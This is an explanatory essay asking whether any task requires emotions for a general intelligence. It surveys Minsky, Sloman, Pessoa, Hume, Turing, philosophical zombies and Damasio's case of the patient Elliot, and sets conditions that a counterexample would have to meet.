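# Are There Tasks That a General Intelligence Cannot Do Without Emotions?

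## The challenge and the meanings of "emotion"

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied the relation between emotion and intelligence, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied it since the 1960s. One question is whether a general intelligence needs emotions. A general intelligence is a human or artificial system that can learn and carry out tasks across most domains, not only those its makers had in mind. Often, one person argues that such a system would need emotions, and another asks for one task that it could not do without them. The request is fair because the claim that emotion is never required applies to every task, so a single task that no general intelligence could do without emotion would refute it.

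In one such exchange, in April 2018, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa wrote in Aeon's *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel* that he doubted true intelligence could exist without emotion, by which an agent recognizes what matters to it. Pessoa imagined a crew of robots on Mars that must find another route when the direct one is blocked and, when time is short, decide which materials to collect first. He also imagined a car breaking down in the desert at the hottest time of day. The driver needs a quick fix that will last to the next town, but an android under no stress might lose hours looking for the ideal repair.

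*Getting Emotional* (2018) is a reply on the philosophy-of-mind blog Conscious Entities. The blogger could not see why choosing between routes and priorities would require the robots to get emotional. A calm driver can also grasp that the situation is urgent, and panic might well hinder finding a repair. The blogger had never come across a practical AI problem that seemed to call for emotion.

The reply seems right about these two examples. A planner that counts each hour in the sun against a plan will choose the quick fix, and it needs only a goal and some arithmetic to do so. It is harder to explain how the planner knows when to stop comparing repairs. Readers of the post then tried to find better examples. One suggested the problem of making two computers fall in love, but this builds emotion into the task, so it doesn't show whether other tasks need it. Another described a robot nurse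 that should not give up too soon on a critically ill patient. Its urge to give care would fade slowly, even after care had become useless, and the reader thought "grief" might be a reasonable name for its state then. But a rule about how long to persist would produce the same nursing, and whether to call that rule "grief" is a question about words.

A task, in this report, is a piece of work with a starting situation, limits on time and other resources, and a result that someone can check. Persuading a stranger to lend money is a task in this sense, but being in love is not. "Behaving like a human" is not a task either until somebody specifies which behaviour and how to score it. Seager, writing about how a machine finds what is relevant, sets a higher standard for generality than "most domains", saying that general intelligence "is supposed to work in any domain". No human meets that standard,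 and a definition that excludes humans would be of little use here.

Engineers have the same disagreement. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion-like states into machines, reports that supporters see emotional capacities as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence. Critics answer that in many systems emotion has no bearing on the core task and only adds complexity. The survey cites an experiment in which people worked with a robot on an assembly task. They found an expressive, apologetic robot more personable than a neutral one, but the expressive robot took significantly longer to finish. This is weak evidence for the critics, because the robot only displayed emotion. A machine can do that without any inner state that does what an emotion does, and the reverse is also possible.

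### Minsky's question

The best-known statement of the issue is older and comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *16.1 Emotion*, a section of the book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) set aside the question of whether intelligent machines could have emotions and asked instead "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, reproduces the sentence from a magazine article, in wording that matches the book, and objects that it takes for granted that machines can have emotions. The question doesn't quite assume this, because if intelligence needs emotion and machines cannot have any, the answer is simply no.

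The sentence is part of an argument about goals. Any goal, however neutral, will conflict with other goals if it lasts long enough. A long project therefore needs some defence against competing interests, and Minsky thought such defences would probably produce what people call emotional reactions. In his example, a person who is trying to work but getting sleepy imagines a rival, Professor Challenger, becomes angry, and stays awake. The part of the mind responsible for work has used anger as a tool, as rationally as a person uses a stick to reach a distant object. A machine with no such defences would drift from one task to another, while one with too strong a commitment would do the same thing for ever. Minsky observed that people call both kinds of behaviour "machinelike".

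In an interview with the online magazine Edge, Minsky went further and called emotions "simply different types of thinking". He described each emotional state as a particular arrangement of the mind's resources. In fear, the mind gives the highest priority to avoiding certain things. In hunger, it puts finding food first, and other systems suppress long-range planning, which may contribute to a sense of panic or urgency. Minsky denied that an emotion includes anything beyond these changes, such as a feeling with its own essence.

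This makes the original question easier to answer than it looks. Any machine that can shift its priorities and cut its planning short when necessary would have emotions in Minsky's sense, or something very close to them. A sceptic could agree that a general intelligence must have these abilities and still deny that it must be emotional.

### What the word covers

A single general intelligence without emotion would refute the claim that general intelligence requires emotion. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman notes in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004) that one example is enough to show that something is possible, although it may be hard to check that the example fits its description. Here the hard part would be checking that the system lacks emotion, because people use the word "emotion" for several different things.

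When a person on a plain sees a herd stampeding towards them, their heart races and their muscles tense. The nineteenth-century James–Lange theory identified emotion with the perception of such bodily reactions. The person also has a conscious experience of fear, which is called felt emotion. The bodily reaction and the felt emotion do not always correspond. *The dark side of emotion*, a review of the neurobiology of emotion, describes a later theory on which a person's emotion depends not only on their physiological arousal but also on how they interpret it in the light of past experience.

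The person has also judged whether the event is new, whether it bears on anything they care about, whether they can control it, and who or what caused it. Psychologists call this appraisal. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, stress that different appraisals of the same event produce different emotions, so an event that frightens one person can excite another and leave a third indifferent. A chess program that rates a position as dangerous does something a little like appraisal, but it has no racing heart and, as far as anyone knows, no experience.

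"Emotion" can also refer to what a state such as fear does. Fear narrows attention to the herd, speeds up decisions, and displaces other plans. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of the emotion itself, not as its after-effects. A functional emotion is an internal state that has effects like these, whether or not anyone feels it. It need not be biological either. Goldenberg and Gross give the example of a crowd under threat, whose collective attention narrows and decisions speed up even though no single body contains the state.

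It is less clear how much a state must affect an agent to count as a functional emotion. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) treats emotions as control processes that bias what an agent retrieves from memory, how it evaluates options and which action it selects. For concreteness, it describes them with three variables: valence (how good or bad things are), arousal and drive. A programmer could satisfy that description with three numbers and a few rules for using them. Goldenberg and Gross require a sustained reorganisation of several systems at once, which such a program might not produce. Two researchers could therefore agree on every detail of how a machine works and still disagree about whether it has functional emotions.

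After the herd has passed, the person may be in an anxious mood for the rest of the day without being afraid of anything in particular. Goldenberg and Gross place emotions between reflexes, which end sooner, and moods, which have less definite limits. This ordering works well for fear but badly for grief or jealousy, which Sloman describes as long-term dispositions that are mostly dormant and surface when something triggers them or other demands on attention subside.

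### Motives, and Hume's point about reason

The person on the plain also wants to stay alive. They wanted this before the herd appeared and will want it afterwards, even when their pulse is normal and they are thinking about something else. This desire is a motive, which is a goal or preference that guides action. Sloman compares a general preference for saving effort, which is fairly permanent, with the fear of a stampede, which passes. Sloman finds them so different that a theory should not put them in the same category unless the category is very broad.

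People confuse motives with emotions partly because of an argument that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. An agent can work out by reasoning that the best way to get A is to do X, then Y, then Z. But as Conscious Entities retells the point, the most that reasoning can show about whether to want A is that the agent should want it if it wants B. The agent then faces the question of whether to want B. The chain has to end in something the agent simply wants, and an agent that wanted nothing would have no grounds for doing anything.

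Hume expressed this by calling reason the slave of the passions, and he counted plain desire as a passion along with grief, hope and fear. The argument depends only on desire. It shows that an agent must have motives, but not that it must have a racing heart, a conscious feeling or a sudden reorganisation of attention. A chess program has a goal, checkmate, and ranks moves by how well they serve it, but hardly anyone would call it emotional for that reason.

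The shift from one to the other is easy to miss. *Spock is a Lie* (2020), an essay against the ideal of the emotionless reasoner, states that "Emotions are how you assign value" and argues that skill in reasoning is of little use to someone without preferences over outcomes. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a reasoner needs preferences. Emotions may supply those preferences in humans, and the usual evidence is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's brain-damaged patients, but that would still be a fact about how humans come by their preferences.

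Commenters on the Conscious Entities post took the opposite view. One wondered what a drive could be if not an emotion. Another argued that an agent must not be able to change its basic motivations by reasoning, since otherwise it could rewrite them at will, and it is unclear what "will" it would then be using. The commenter concluded that intelligence needs motivations sealed in a black box, and that these are more or less what we mean by emotions. The argument for sealing motivations is good, but the argument for calling them emotions is weaker, because sealing them only restricts access. A programmer can put an objective where a system's planner cannot alter it, and this does not make the objective resemble fear or grief.

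An agent also needs few motives to start with. Conscious Entities points out that a wish to survive soon generates further goals, such as finding food and shelter. Damasio and a colleague, Kingson Man, have proposed building robots around such a wish. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, these robots would monitor their own internal state to detect threats to their existence, and the two researchers describe them as machines with feelings. An engineer could build and test the monitoring and the goal, but the design does not establish whether a robot with both would feel anything.

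Some cases are borderline. Minsky discussed hunger together with fear. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever started to use hunger as an example of an emotion that misleads people where food is abundant, then stopped to ask whether it counts as one and called the matter debatable. Borderline cases are no reason to give up the distinction, but anyone who says that intelligence needs emotion must say whether a machine that seeks out a charging point when its battery runs low already has emotion in their sense.

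### Sloman's dilemma

Sloman argued that "intelligence needs emotion" is either trivial or false, depending on what "emotion" means. If it covers all goals and preferences, the claim means only that an agent needs motives to act, which nobody disputes. If it refers to one part of a system disrupting the normal working of another, as when people are too upset to think, the claim is false because such disruption tends to spoil sensible decisions.

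Part of the case rests on a distinction between what intelligence requires and what comes along with it. In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that detect urgent problems and interrupt whatever else is going on, and that these mechanisms would inevitably make emotional states possible. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman rejected that reading because a mechanism can be necessary even if one of its side effects is not. The same objection applies to Minsky's argument about long projects, which require defences that are likely to produce emotional reactions. Sloman also raised it against Damasio, who in Sloman's view had inferred that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. The damage could impair both because they depend on the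 same machinery, even if neither depends on the other.

If the side effect is inevitable, however, every general intelligence in a fast-changing world will be capable of emotional states. The sceptic can then claim only that, on any given task, the interrupting mechanism is what helps, and that the system could succeed without entering an emotional state.

Sloman's dilemma also leaves out some possibilities. Goldenberg and Gross's functional sense of emotion, a temporary reorganisation of attention, speed and readiness to act, falls between "any goal or preference" and "disruption". It is more than a preference, and it can help as well as hinder. For example, it helps a person who sees a stampede to stop thinking about lunch. The claim that a general intelligence needs states of this kind is neither empty nor obviously false, and nor is the claim that it needs felt emotion, which Sloman's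 two options do not mention. Sloman is most persuasive against people who switch between senses, defending the claim about motives when challenged and then drawing conclusions about fear and love. This is why one of the four conditions for a counterexample is that it use a fixed sense of "emotion" that is narrower than having goals.

### Whether reasoning can be separated from emotion

Pessoa would object to the whole procedure. He wrote in the Aeon essay that emotion and cognition "can't be teased apart", and that labelling a behaviour as one or the other is a linguistic short cut. *Adolescent Emotional Maturation through Divergent Models of Brain Organization* summarises his view as holding that emotion, feeling and cognition are conceptual distinctions within a single integrated event. If so, "reasoning alone" may not describe anything people do, and asking for a task that it could not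 accomplish compares human thought with something that doesn't exist.

Considerable evidence supports the anatomical part of this. *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions* reports that theorists increasingly reject a categorical difference between emotion and cognition, partly because brain imaging shows that the processes overlap. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that textbooks long presented as its emotion centre, has two-way connections with much of the cortex, including regions involved in deliberation. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, signals from the amygdala affect attention, working memory and decisions, while signals from the prefrontal cortex can strengthen or weaken the amygdala's responses.

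The integration may not be uniform. *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex* discusses imaging studies that propose an upper "cognitive" field and a lower "emotional" field in both the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Experiments on macaques suggest a similar division in the insula. According to the paper, though, the traditional separation probably misses how closely the mechanisms are related. So researchers can find differences of emphasis between neighbouring patches of cortex, but nothing like an emotion module that they could remove without changing the rest of the mind.

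Evidence from humans is hard to interpret because emotion and cognition are mixed in the brain. This is true during every task people perform, even long division, so the presence of emotion during a task doesn't show that the task requires it. When a brain injury impairs both emotion and judgement, it is hard to rule out that the injury also damaged something else that judgement depends on.

We can conclude much less about machines from Pessoa's evidence, because it concerns one kind of brain, which evolution built by reusing old parts for new purposes. The human mouth and throat serve both eating and speech, so an injury can ruin both, but a loudspeaker produces speech without any parts for eating. A designer who starts from different parts may likewise be able to separate functions that evolution combined.

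Pessoa could reply that he does not mean anatomical integration. MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017) reports his advice to robot builders that adding an emotion component is not enough, and that the whole design should integrate emotion with cognition. On that reading, how much things matter to the agent should affect its perception, memory and planning throughout. This is reasonable engineering advice, but a planner that weighs every observation by its bearing on the planner's goals would seem to follow it, and then the claim is again about motives.

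His own claims are also narrower than the slogan that intelligence needs emotion. In the Aeon essay, he exempts the intelligence that wins at chess or Go and refers to the kind that humans recognise as intelligence. *Modeling Emotion to Enable Intelligent Behavior in Robots* (Belkaïd and Pessoa, 2023) calls a stronger integration of emotion-related processes critical for "intelligent, human-like behavior". That may well be right and still not answer the sceptic, because a machine could learn and carry out tasks across most domains without doing them as humans do.

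## What a counterexample would have to show

The believer could refute the sceptic with one task that no system without emotions could do. To show that a task is of this kind, the believer has to rule out every emotionless system that might do it, including systems that nobody has built. The sceptic has an easier job, because a single emotionless system that does the task would refute the claim that it needs emotion.

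The sceptic's claim can also take a weaker or a stronger form. "For every task, some emotionless system can do it" allows a different system for each task. "Some emotionless system can do every task" requires one system that does them all, so a sceptic could not establish it by answering each proposed task with a different specialised program. The weaker claim still supports the stronger one more than it seems to, because a general intelligence can use tools. If a narrow program does a task without emotion, a general system can call on that program, unless the difficulty lies in knowing when to call on it. In that case, the believer should have named knowing when to call on it as the task.

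Turing (1950) describes a task that provably no digital computer can do. The task is to take the full specification of any machine and determine whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For any digital computer, one can construct a case that it will get wrong or never answer, however long it has. Another computer may get that case right, but it will fail on others. The task is precisely defined, and the proof covers every possible digital computer. Nobody has produced a comparable proof that a task requires emotions. Evidence short of a proof may still be persuasive, but it supports only a weaker claim.

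### The burden of proof

Turing also listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love and learn from experience. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each built for a narrow purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English. The belief that intelligence needs emotion may have a similar origin, because for most of history every general intelligence that anyone had met was a human being with emotions.

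John von Neumann had a famous answer to such claims. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) recalls a 1948 talk in Princeton at which someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did just that. This is a good answer to a vague claim, but it implies that a machine can do any task we can state precisely, which is false. "Find a drug that cures this cancer" is a precise request, but it doesn't include a method for finding the drug. Turing's yes-or-no questions are also precise, and no computer can answer them all. Jaynes more carefully says that the only operations beyond a machine are those that we cannot describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps. Describing an operation in detail takes far more than saying what would count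 as success.

The sceptic has a burden too. "No task needs emotion" is a claim about every task, and "you haven't named one" does not prove it. Jaynes would class the inference as a weak syllogism: if A is true then B is true; B is true; therefore A becomes more plausible. Here A is the claim that no such task exists, and B is the fact that people have looked for one and found nothing. How much more plausible A becomes depends on how likely they were to find nothing anyway:

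odds after the search = odds before × P(nothing found, if no such task exists) ÷ P(nothing found, if one exists)

Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether any task requires emotions. If a search would miss an existing task four times out of five, an empty search multiplies the odds that no such task exists by 1 ÷ 0.8, raising the probability from 50% to about 56%. If the search would miss it only one time in ten, the probability rises to about 91%. Searching through arguments in essays and blog comments is probably closer to the first case, because it is hard to prove that no emotionless system could do a task even when that is true, and people have had little experience of emotionless minds against which to check their guesses.

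It seems fairest to expect anyone who makes a claim to support it. Someone who says that a particular task needs emotion has to show that it does, and someone who says that no task does needs a positive reason, such as a general method for replacing emotions with something else. A person who is unconvinced by both doesn't need an argument.

### Tasks with emotion in the definition

An emotionless system cannot "grieve sincerely" or "write a poem from your own heartbreak", but these are not useful counterexamples, because the tasks require emotion by definition. Turing quotes a well-known example from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Even a perfect sonnet from an unfeeling machine would fail this test, because Jefferson made emotion part of the requirement.

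In reply, Turing described a task that an examiner could score. The examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet answers that "spring" wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one, even though Christmas is a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep this up. The exchange shows how to meet the first condition for a counterexample, which is that the task and its measure of success are defined without reference to the performer's emotions.

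A task can involve other people's emotions without requiring the performer to have any. Turing's list of things machines supposedly cannot do includes both falling in love and making someone fall in love with the machine. Falling in love requires the performer to feel an emotion by definition, but a swindler may make someone else fall in love without feeling any love.

One might object that this condition excludes what people care about most. A widow may want a friend who shares her grief, not just one who finds the right words. Li and colleagues cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship". Turkle may well be right, and an unfeeling machine may be unable to be a friend in the full sense. But more skill would not change that, just as a more skillful copy of a painting would still not be the original. If the lack of feeling does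 affect the results, for example if the widow sees through the machine after a month and stops talking to it, the believer can define the task by that result. Turing similarly thought that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream mattered because it contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of friendship between people and machines.

### A fixed sense of the word

The second condition, a fixed sense of "emotion" narrower than having goals, rules out "have any goal at all" as a task that needs emotion. That task needs emotion only if every goal counts as an emotion. This is one side of Sloman's dilemma, where "emotion" is defined so broadly that the claim that intelligence needs emotions is empty.

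*Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) presents a harder case. It proposes that emotional values select a task and cognitive abilities complete it. It concludes that an AI at or above the human level would need a range of finely graded emotional states that are functionally equivalent to human emotions, though they need not feel the same. Choosing among tasks is a reasonable candidate because it can be scored, for example by giving a system ten jobs and time for four, then measuring the value of what it gets done. But a laptop's operating system constantly chooses which job to run next by comparing priorities. If those priorities are emotional values, the laptop has emotions and the claim is again about goals. If they are not, a defender of the claim has to show what a scheduler with better priorities and no emotions would still get wrong.

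The sense of "emotion" also has to stay the same once the results are in, because changing it afterwards can protect a claim from any possible evidence. A believer may say that a seemingly unemotional machine must have had emotions after all because it succeeded, while a sceptic may deny that a machine's fear-like state was ever real fear, even if that machine succeeded where others failed.

A sense of "emotion" can be narrower than "goal" and still make the answer too easy. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that a judgement is essential to anger, presumably the judgement that somebody has wronged you, but that feeling and bodily change are not. (Vaidya thinks that rage does require feeling.) On this view, a machine with general intelligence could be angry. But if the judgement is the anger, then working out whether a business partner has wronged you requires anger by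 definition, and the task fails as a counterexample for the same reason as sincere grieving.

### Removing emotion and nothing else

Pessoa's android in the desert lacks the driver's stress, but it also seems to lack any concern about the time, so the missing stress may not explain its failure. The third condition is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by requiring that the system fail when emotion is the only thing missing.

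Brain injuries provide most of the human evidence, and they rarely meet this condition. The usual inference is that a task needs emotion if patients do badly at it after damage to a region that contributes to emotion, such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) at the lower middle of the frontal lobes. But an injury removes everything the region did, and may also cut fibres that were only passing through. As Sloman objected to Damasio, emotion and the ability to do the task may merely share a mechanism, just as a kitchen light and a freezer can share a fuse without the freezer needing the light.

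Neuropsychologists use a standard method called double dissociation to separate abilities. They look for one patient who has lost ability X but kept Y, and another who has lost Y but kept X. The first patient alone would not be enough, since Y might just be easier and so survive more damage. With both patients, it is hard to argue that X and Y are one ability, or that either always needs the other.

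This method suits the sceptic better than the believer. A patient who has lost the relevant emotion and still does the task well is evidence that the task does not need that emotion, even in humans. A patient with normal emotions who fails the task shows only that the task needs other things as well. The believer hopes to find that patients who lose the emotion always lose the ability too, but this would also happen if the two merely depended on a shared mechanism.

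People who think a task requires an emotion can strengthen their evidence by studying several ways of dulling that emotion. Suppose a drug, a spinal injury and a frontal injury all dull it by different mechanisms, and performance falls each time in proportion to the dulling. It would then be less convincing to attribute the drop to a mechanism that the emotion and the task share, and less convincing still if performance recovered when the emotion did.

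Experiments on machines can mislead, even though a programmer can delete one component and leave the others alone. If "fear" means whatever narrows attention and speeds up decisions in danger, then deleting it removes both of those functions, and it is hardly surprising when the machine fails. The failure shows that the machine needs something to perform those functions, but not that it needs the particular mechanism that was deleted.

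### Substitutes

Many functions have more than one possible mechanism, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. For example, a lever and a needle that pumps in air can both remove a cork from a bottle. Philosophers argue that the same is true of minds, and that a state such as pain could exist in brains built quite differently from ours, or in something other than a brain. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, point out that artificial hearts and kidneys are possible and ask why artificial brains should not be.

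The fourth condition is that no substitute for the emotion can do the task with comparable resources. Even if people fail a task without a certain emotion, a machine might do it with something else. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove before it burns fails this condition. People rely on pain and fear to do it, but a machine needs only a temperature sensor connected to a motor.

IAI's *A Puzzle About Emotional Robots* has a more difficult example. A loaf costs £1 in one shop and £2 in another, so a rational shopper goes to the first. But the cheap shop treats its workers badly, the expensive one is where the shopper's ex may be, the route to the cheap one goes up a steep hill, and so on without end. The essay concludes that outside isolated environments with few options, robots must be emotional to cut short endless deliberation. But a robot could also stop deliberating after two minutes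 and take the best option it had found. That might lead to worse choices than emotion would. To show that robots must be emotional, someone would have to compare the two methods on the same decisions with the same amount of computation.

The condition includes the words "at comparable cost" because nothing could meet it if resources were unlimited. A table listing the right response to every possible situation could replace any mental ability, but nobody could build one. At the other extreme, if a substitute for emotion used only 5% more electricity, that would not show that emotion is necessary. There is no exact line between these extremes, but the comparison should include time, energy, training data and mistakes. It should also include the drawbacks of emotion. Li and colleagues report one view that these could, in extreme cases, include human-like irrationality.

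Multiple realisability helps those who believe that some tasks require emotions in one way. If fear is a functional state, then a mechanism in a machine that does everything fear does is fear, even though it is made of different parts, so it cannot be a substitute for fear. A two-minute timer that interrupts deliberation is a substitute under Goldenberg and Gross's definition, because they require an emotion to involve a sustained reorganisation of several systems. Someone who counted any interruption of deliberation as emotional would have to call the timer an emotion. A stricter definition of emotion makes the believer's claim more interesting, but it also leaves more substitutes to rule out.

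### Humans, limited systems and all possible systems

Suppose experiments show that people who have lost a certain emotion, and nothing else, cannot do a task. Then humans, given the brains they have, need that emotion for the task. One person who lacked the emotion and did the task as well as other people would overturn this conclusion. But even if the conclusion held, it would not refute the sceptic, who can accept any number of facts about human brains.

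A bolder claim is that any system with limited time and data needs emotion for the task. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, develops Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotion is nature's solution to the problem of finding what is relevant. Finite brains do face that problem, but nature's solution need not be the only one. To show that it is, one would have to argue from the limits on time and data that any system that solves the problem within them must have a state with the defining features of an emotion. Computer scientists have proved results of this general form. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items, including methods nobody has invented yet, needs at least a certain number of comparisons in the worst case. Without such a proof, repeated failures to build a substitute for emotion would be weak evidence of the kind Jaynes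 describes, though stronger the harder people had tried.

The strongest claim is that no possible system could do the task without emotions. Arguments about speed or overload cannot support this claim, because a system with unlimited time and memory could examine every option without having to narrow its attention. The claim would need a proof as general as Turing's, or a demonstration that the idea of an emotionless system doing the task is contradictory.

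Sceptics can also prove less than they think, because "could" has several meanings. Flanagan and Polger distinguish what logic rules out, what the laws of nature rule out, and what is very unlikely. Their example of the last is the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the moon within the month, which logic and physics both allow. Maitzen (2014), answering a question from the public about whether reason alone can produce knowledge, saw nothing in the concept of knowledge to prevent it, but allowed that emotion might be essential to some kinds of knowledge. That is a reasonable answer to the boldest claim, but it barely addresses the claim about limited systems, which matters most in practice because every system anyone builds will have limits.

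### Whether a task could require feeling

This applies most easily to functional emotion. Felt emotion needs separate treatment, which Megill (2014) provides in *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. Megill responds to the claim that machine intelligence will fall short of human intelligence because machines lack emotional "qualia", the conscious experiences of emotion. Megill accepts that emotion plays various roles in cognition and asks whether the experience is essential to them. Of four possible positions, Megill rejects one, largely on empirical grounds. The other three suggest that a machine without emotional qualia might still do the same cognitive work, even if qualia play an important part when humans do it.

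People who disagree about what feelings do in humans could still agree that a machine can manage without them. One may think that feelings merely accompany the brain's activity. Another may think that feelings help people perform tasks, but that some other mechanism could play the same role in a machine. The objection to machines requires the much stronger view that feelings play a role nothing else could. There is evidence against this view for at least some abilities. Flanagan and Polger consider the suggestion that an animal has to feel pain or lust to learn what is dangerous or whom to mate with in its own surroundings. They reply that much human learning is not conscious and that computers learn without awareness. They do suspect that consciousness helps people learn, but that claim is about humans.

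They also defend "conscious inessentialism", the general thesis that a system could in principle carry out any intelligent activity without the conscious experience that accompanies it in us. The usual illustration is the philosopher's zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes zombies as creatures that are physically exactly like us and behave just like us but have no experiences. Few people, if any, think zombies exist, but many philosophers find them conceivable and some think them possible.

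The philosopher Todd Moody in effect proposed a behavioural task that only conscious beings could do. He granted that zombies who grew up among us could learn to talk about dreams and seeing, but argued that a planet of zombies would never invent such words. This is a better candidate than most, because an observer could check the result without knowing what anyone feels. Flanagan and Polger answer with a story in which zombies keep bumping into trees and start to warn each other. The zombies come to use "seeing" for having one's light sensors pointed the right way, and later "dreams" for the stories their speech centres produce while they recharge. Flanagan and Polger admit that zombies are extremely unlikely to develop our mental vocabulary, but a possible case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. If an isolated population did invent a rich vocabulary for experience, that might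 be good evidence that its members had experiences, but it would not show that the invention required them.

The zombie idea has fierce critics, including Dennett (1995), who calls it an "insupportable hypothesis" in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*. If zombies are possible, no behaviour strictly requires feeling, because a zombie would behave the same way without it. But even if Dennett is right and zombies are impossible, that does little to show that a task requires feeling. Any exact physical copy of a person would have feelings, but a machine built differently might do the same task without them.

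An experiment could not easily settle the matter, because it would have to remove the feeling and leave the rest of the system alone. The National Humanities Center's *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) notes that only the one who feels can observe feeling, and that a robot indistinguishable from us would insist that it feels. Researchers can make some progress with people, whose reports they have reason to trust, by comparing behavior with and without reported feelings. With an unfamiliar machine, they could not tell whether it had a feeling to begin with or whether they had removed it.

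The believer could still appeal to a theory of consciousness. If feeling consists in a certain organisation of attention, memory and evaluation, and no system could do some task without that organisation, then the task requires feeling. However, performance on the task could support only the claim that the task requires that organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes why it is so difficult to show that feeling consists in it: after cognitive science has explained how a system processes sights and sounds, it is still an open question why there is any experience of them.

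## Choosing between options that are nearly equal

When two options are almost equally good, reasoning reveals little difference between them and can continue for a long time. Perhaps only a feeling can settle the choice. People who argue this usually cite patients who kept their intelligence after brain damage but lost much of their emotion and much of their ability to decide. Damasio made these patients famous, especially a man he called Elliot.

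### Elliot

*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) identifies Elliot as EVR, the subject of a 1985 case report by Paul Eslinger and Damasio. EVR was a 35-year-old accountant whose personality began to change, according to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006). Doctors found a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio compares its size to a small orange. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot recovered, but was left with damage to the vmPFC on both sides and to the white matter at the core of the right frontal lobe.

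Afterwards he could not manage a working day. He might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance to the case. Or he might stop sorting and read one of them until evening. He put all his savings into a business with a partner his friends had warned him about, and lost everything. His marriage ended, and so did a second one soon afterwards. The accounts differ on some details. Loring and Meador write that EVR resigned to go into business, while in Damasio's book his employer dismisses him first.

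Psychologists could find almost nothing wrong with him. His IQ was in the superior range, and he passed tests that usually expose frontal damage. In one, he had to sort cards by a rule that the examiner kept changing, and in another, estimate quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested whether Elliot had lost his social knowledge, and the two published the results in 1991. Elliot did as well as healthy people at suggesting how to calm a spouse after breaking their flowerpot, working out how a newcomer might make friends in a neighbourhood, and predicting from a cartoon how a social scene would turn out. He did better than they did at considering consequences, such as those of keeping the extra money when a bank teller pays out too much. He also reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. At the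 end of one session, after listing many workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio noted that these tasks mostly required Elliot to think of possibilities, not to pick one and deal with the consequences. Elliot's scores therefore show that he had the knowledge needed to make a decision, but they don't explain what went wrong when he had to make one.

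Damasio was slow to notice the change in Elliot's emotions. Elliot described the ruin of his life as if he were a spectator, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot remarked that such things had once stirred strong emotions in him but no longer did. By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom made poor decisions and had flat emotions. Damasio came to think that the loss of emotion was part of the cause of the poor decisions.

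### The icy road and the two dates

The story most relevant to near-equal options is about a patient who drove to Damasio's laboratory on a winter day after freezing rain. On the way, he saw a woman skid on a patch of ice, panic, brake and slide into a ditch. He then drove calmly over the same patch, and later explained how to drive on ice correctly. Damasio concedes that lacking a normal emotional reaction helped the patient greatly here, since most people would have had to stop themselves from braking.

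The next day Damasio offered him two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. For most of half an hour the patient went through his appointment book and gave reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. The researchers then told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine", put the book away and left.

Damasio calls the man choosing between two dates only "one of our patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage", though he uses the name Elliot freely elsewhere in the book. The man could have been Elliot or any of the other patients the group had studied, but many people assume he was Elliot. Silicon Canals, a technology website, says he had an operation for a brain tumour and reached no decision at all.

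Assuming the two patients are the same man makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Elliot's test scores were unusually good, even for a patient of this kind, but Damasio does not give scores for the other patient. If he was not Elliot, we cannot assume that his reasoning was otherwise intact. Elliot's afternoon with the client's documents is a safer example because we know much more about him.

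### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. He introduces it with the example of a business owner who must decide whether to meet a valuable client who is also the archenemy of the owner's best friend. To decide by calculation alone, the owner would have to estimate the income from the client over many years and the harm of losing the friend, and then express both in the same unit. Working memory cannot hold that many intermediate results. Damasio thinks that a gut feeling normally removes some of the options before any such calculation starts.

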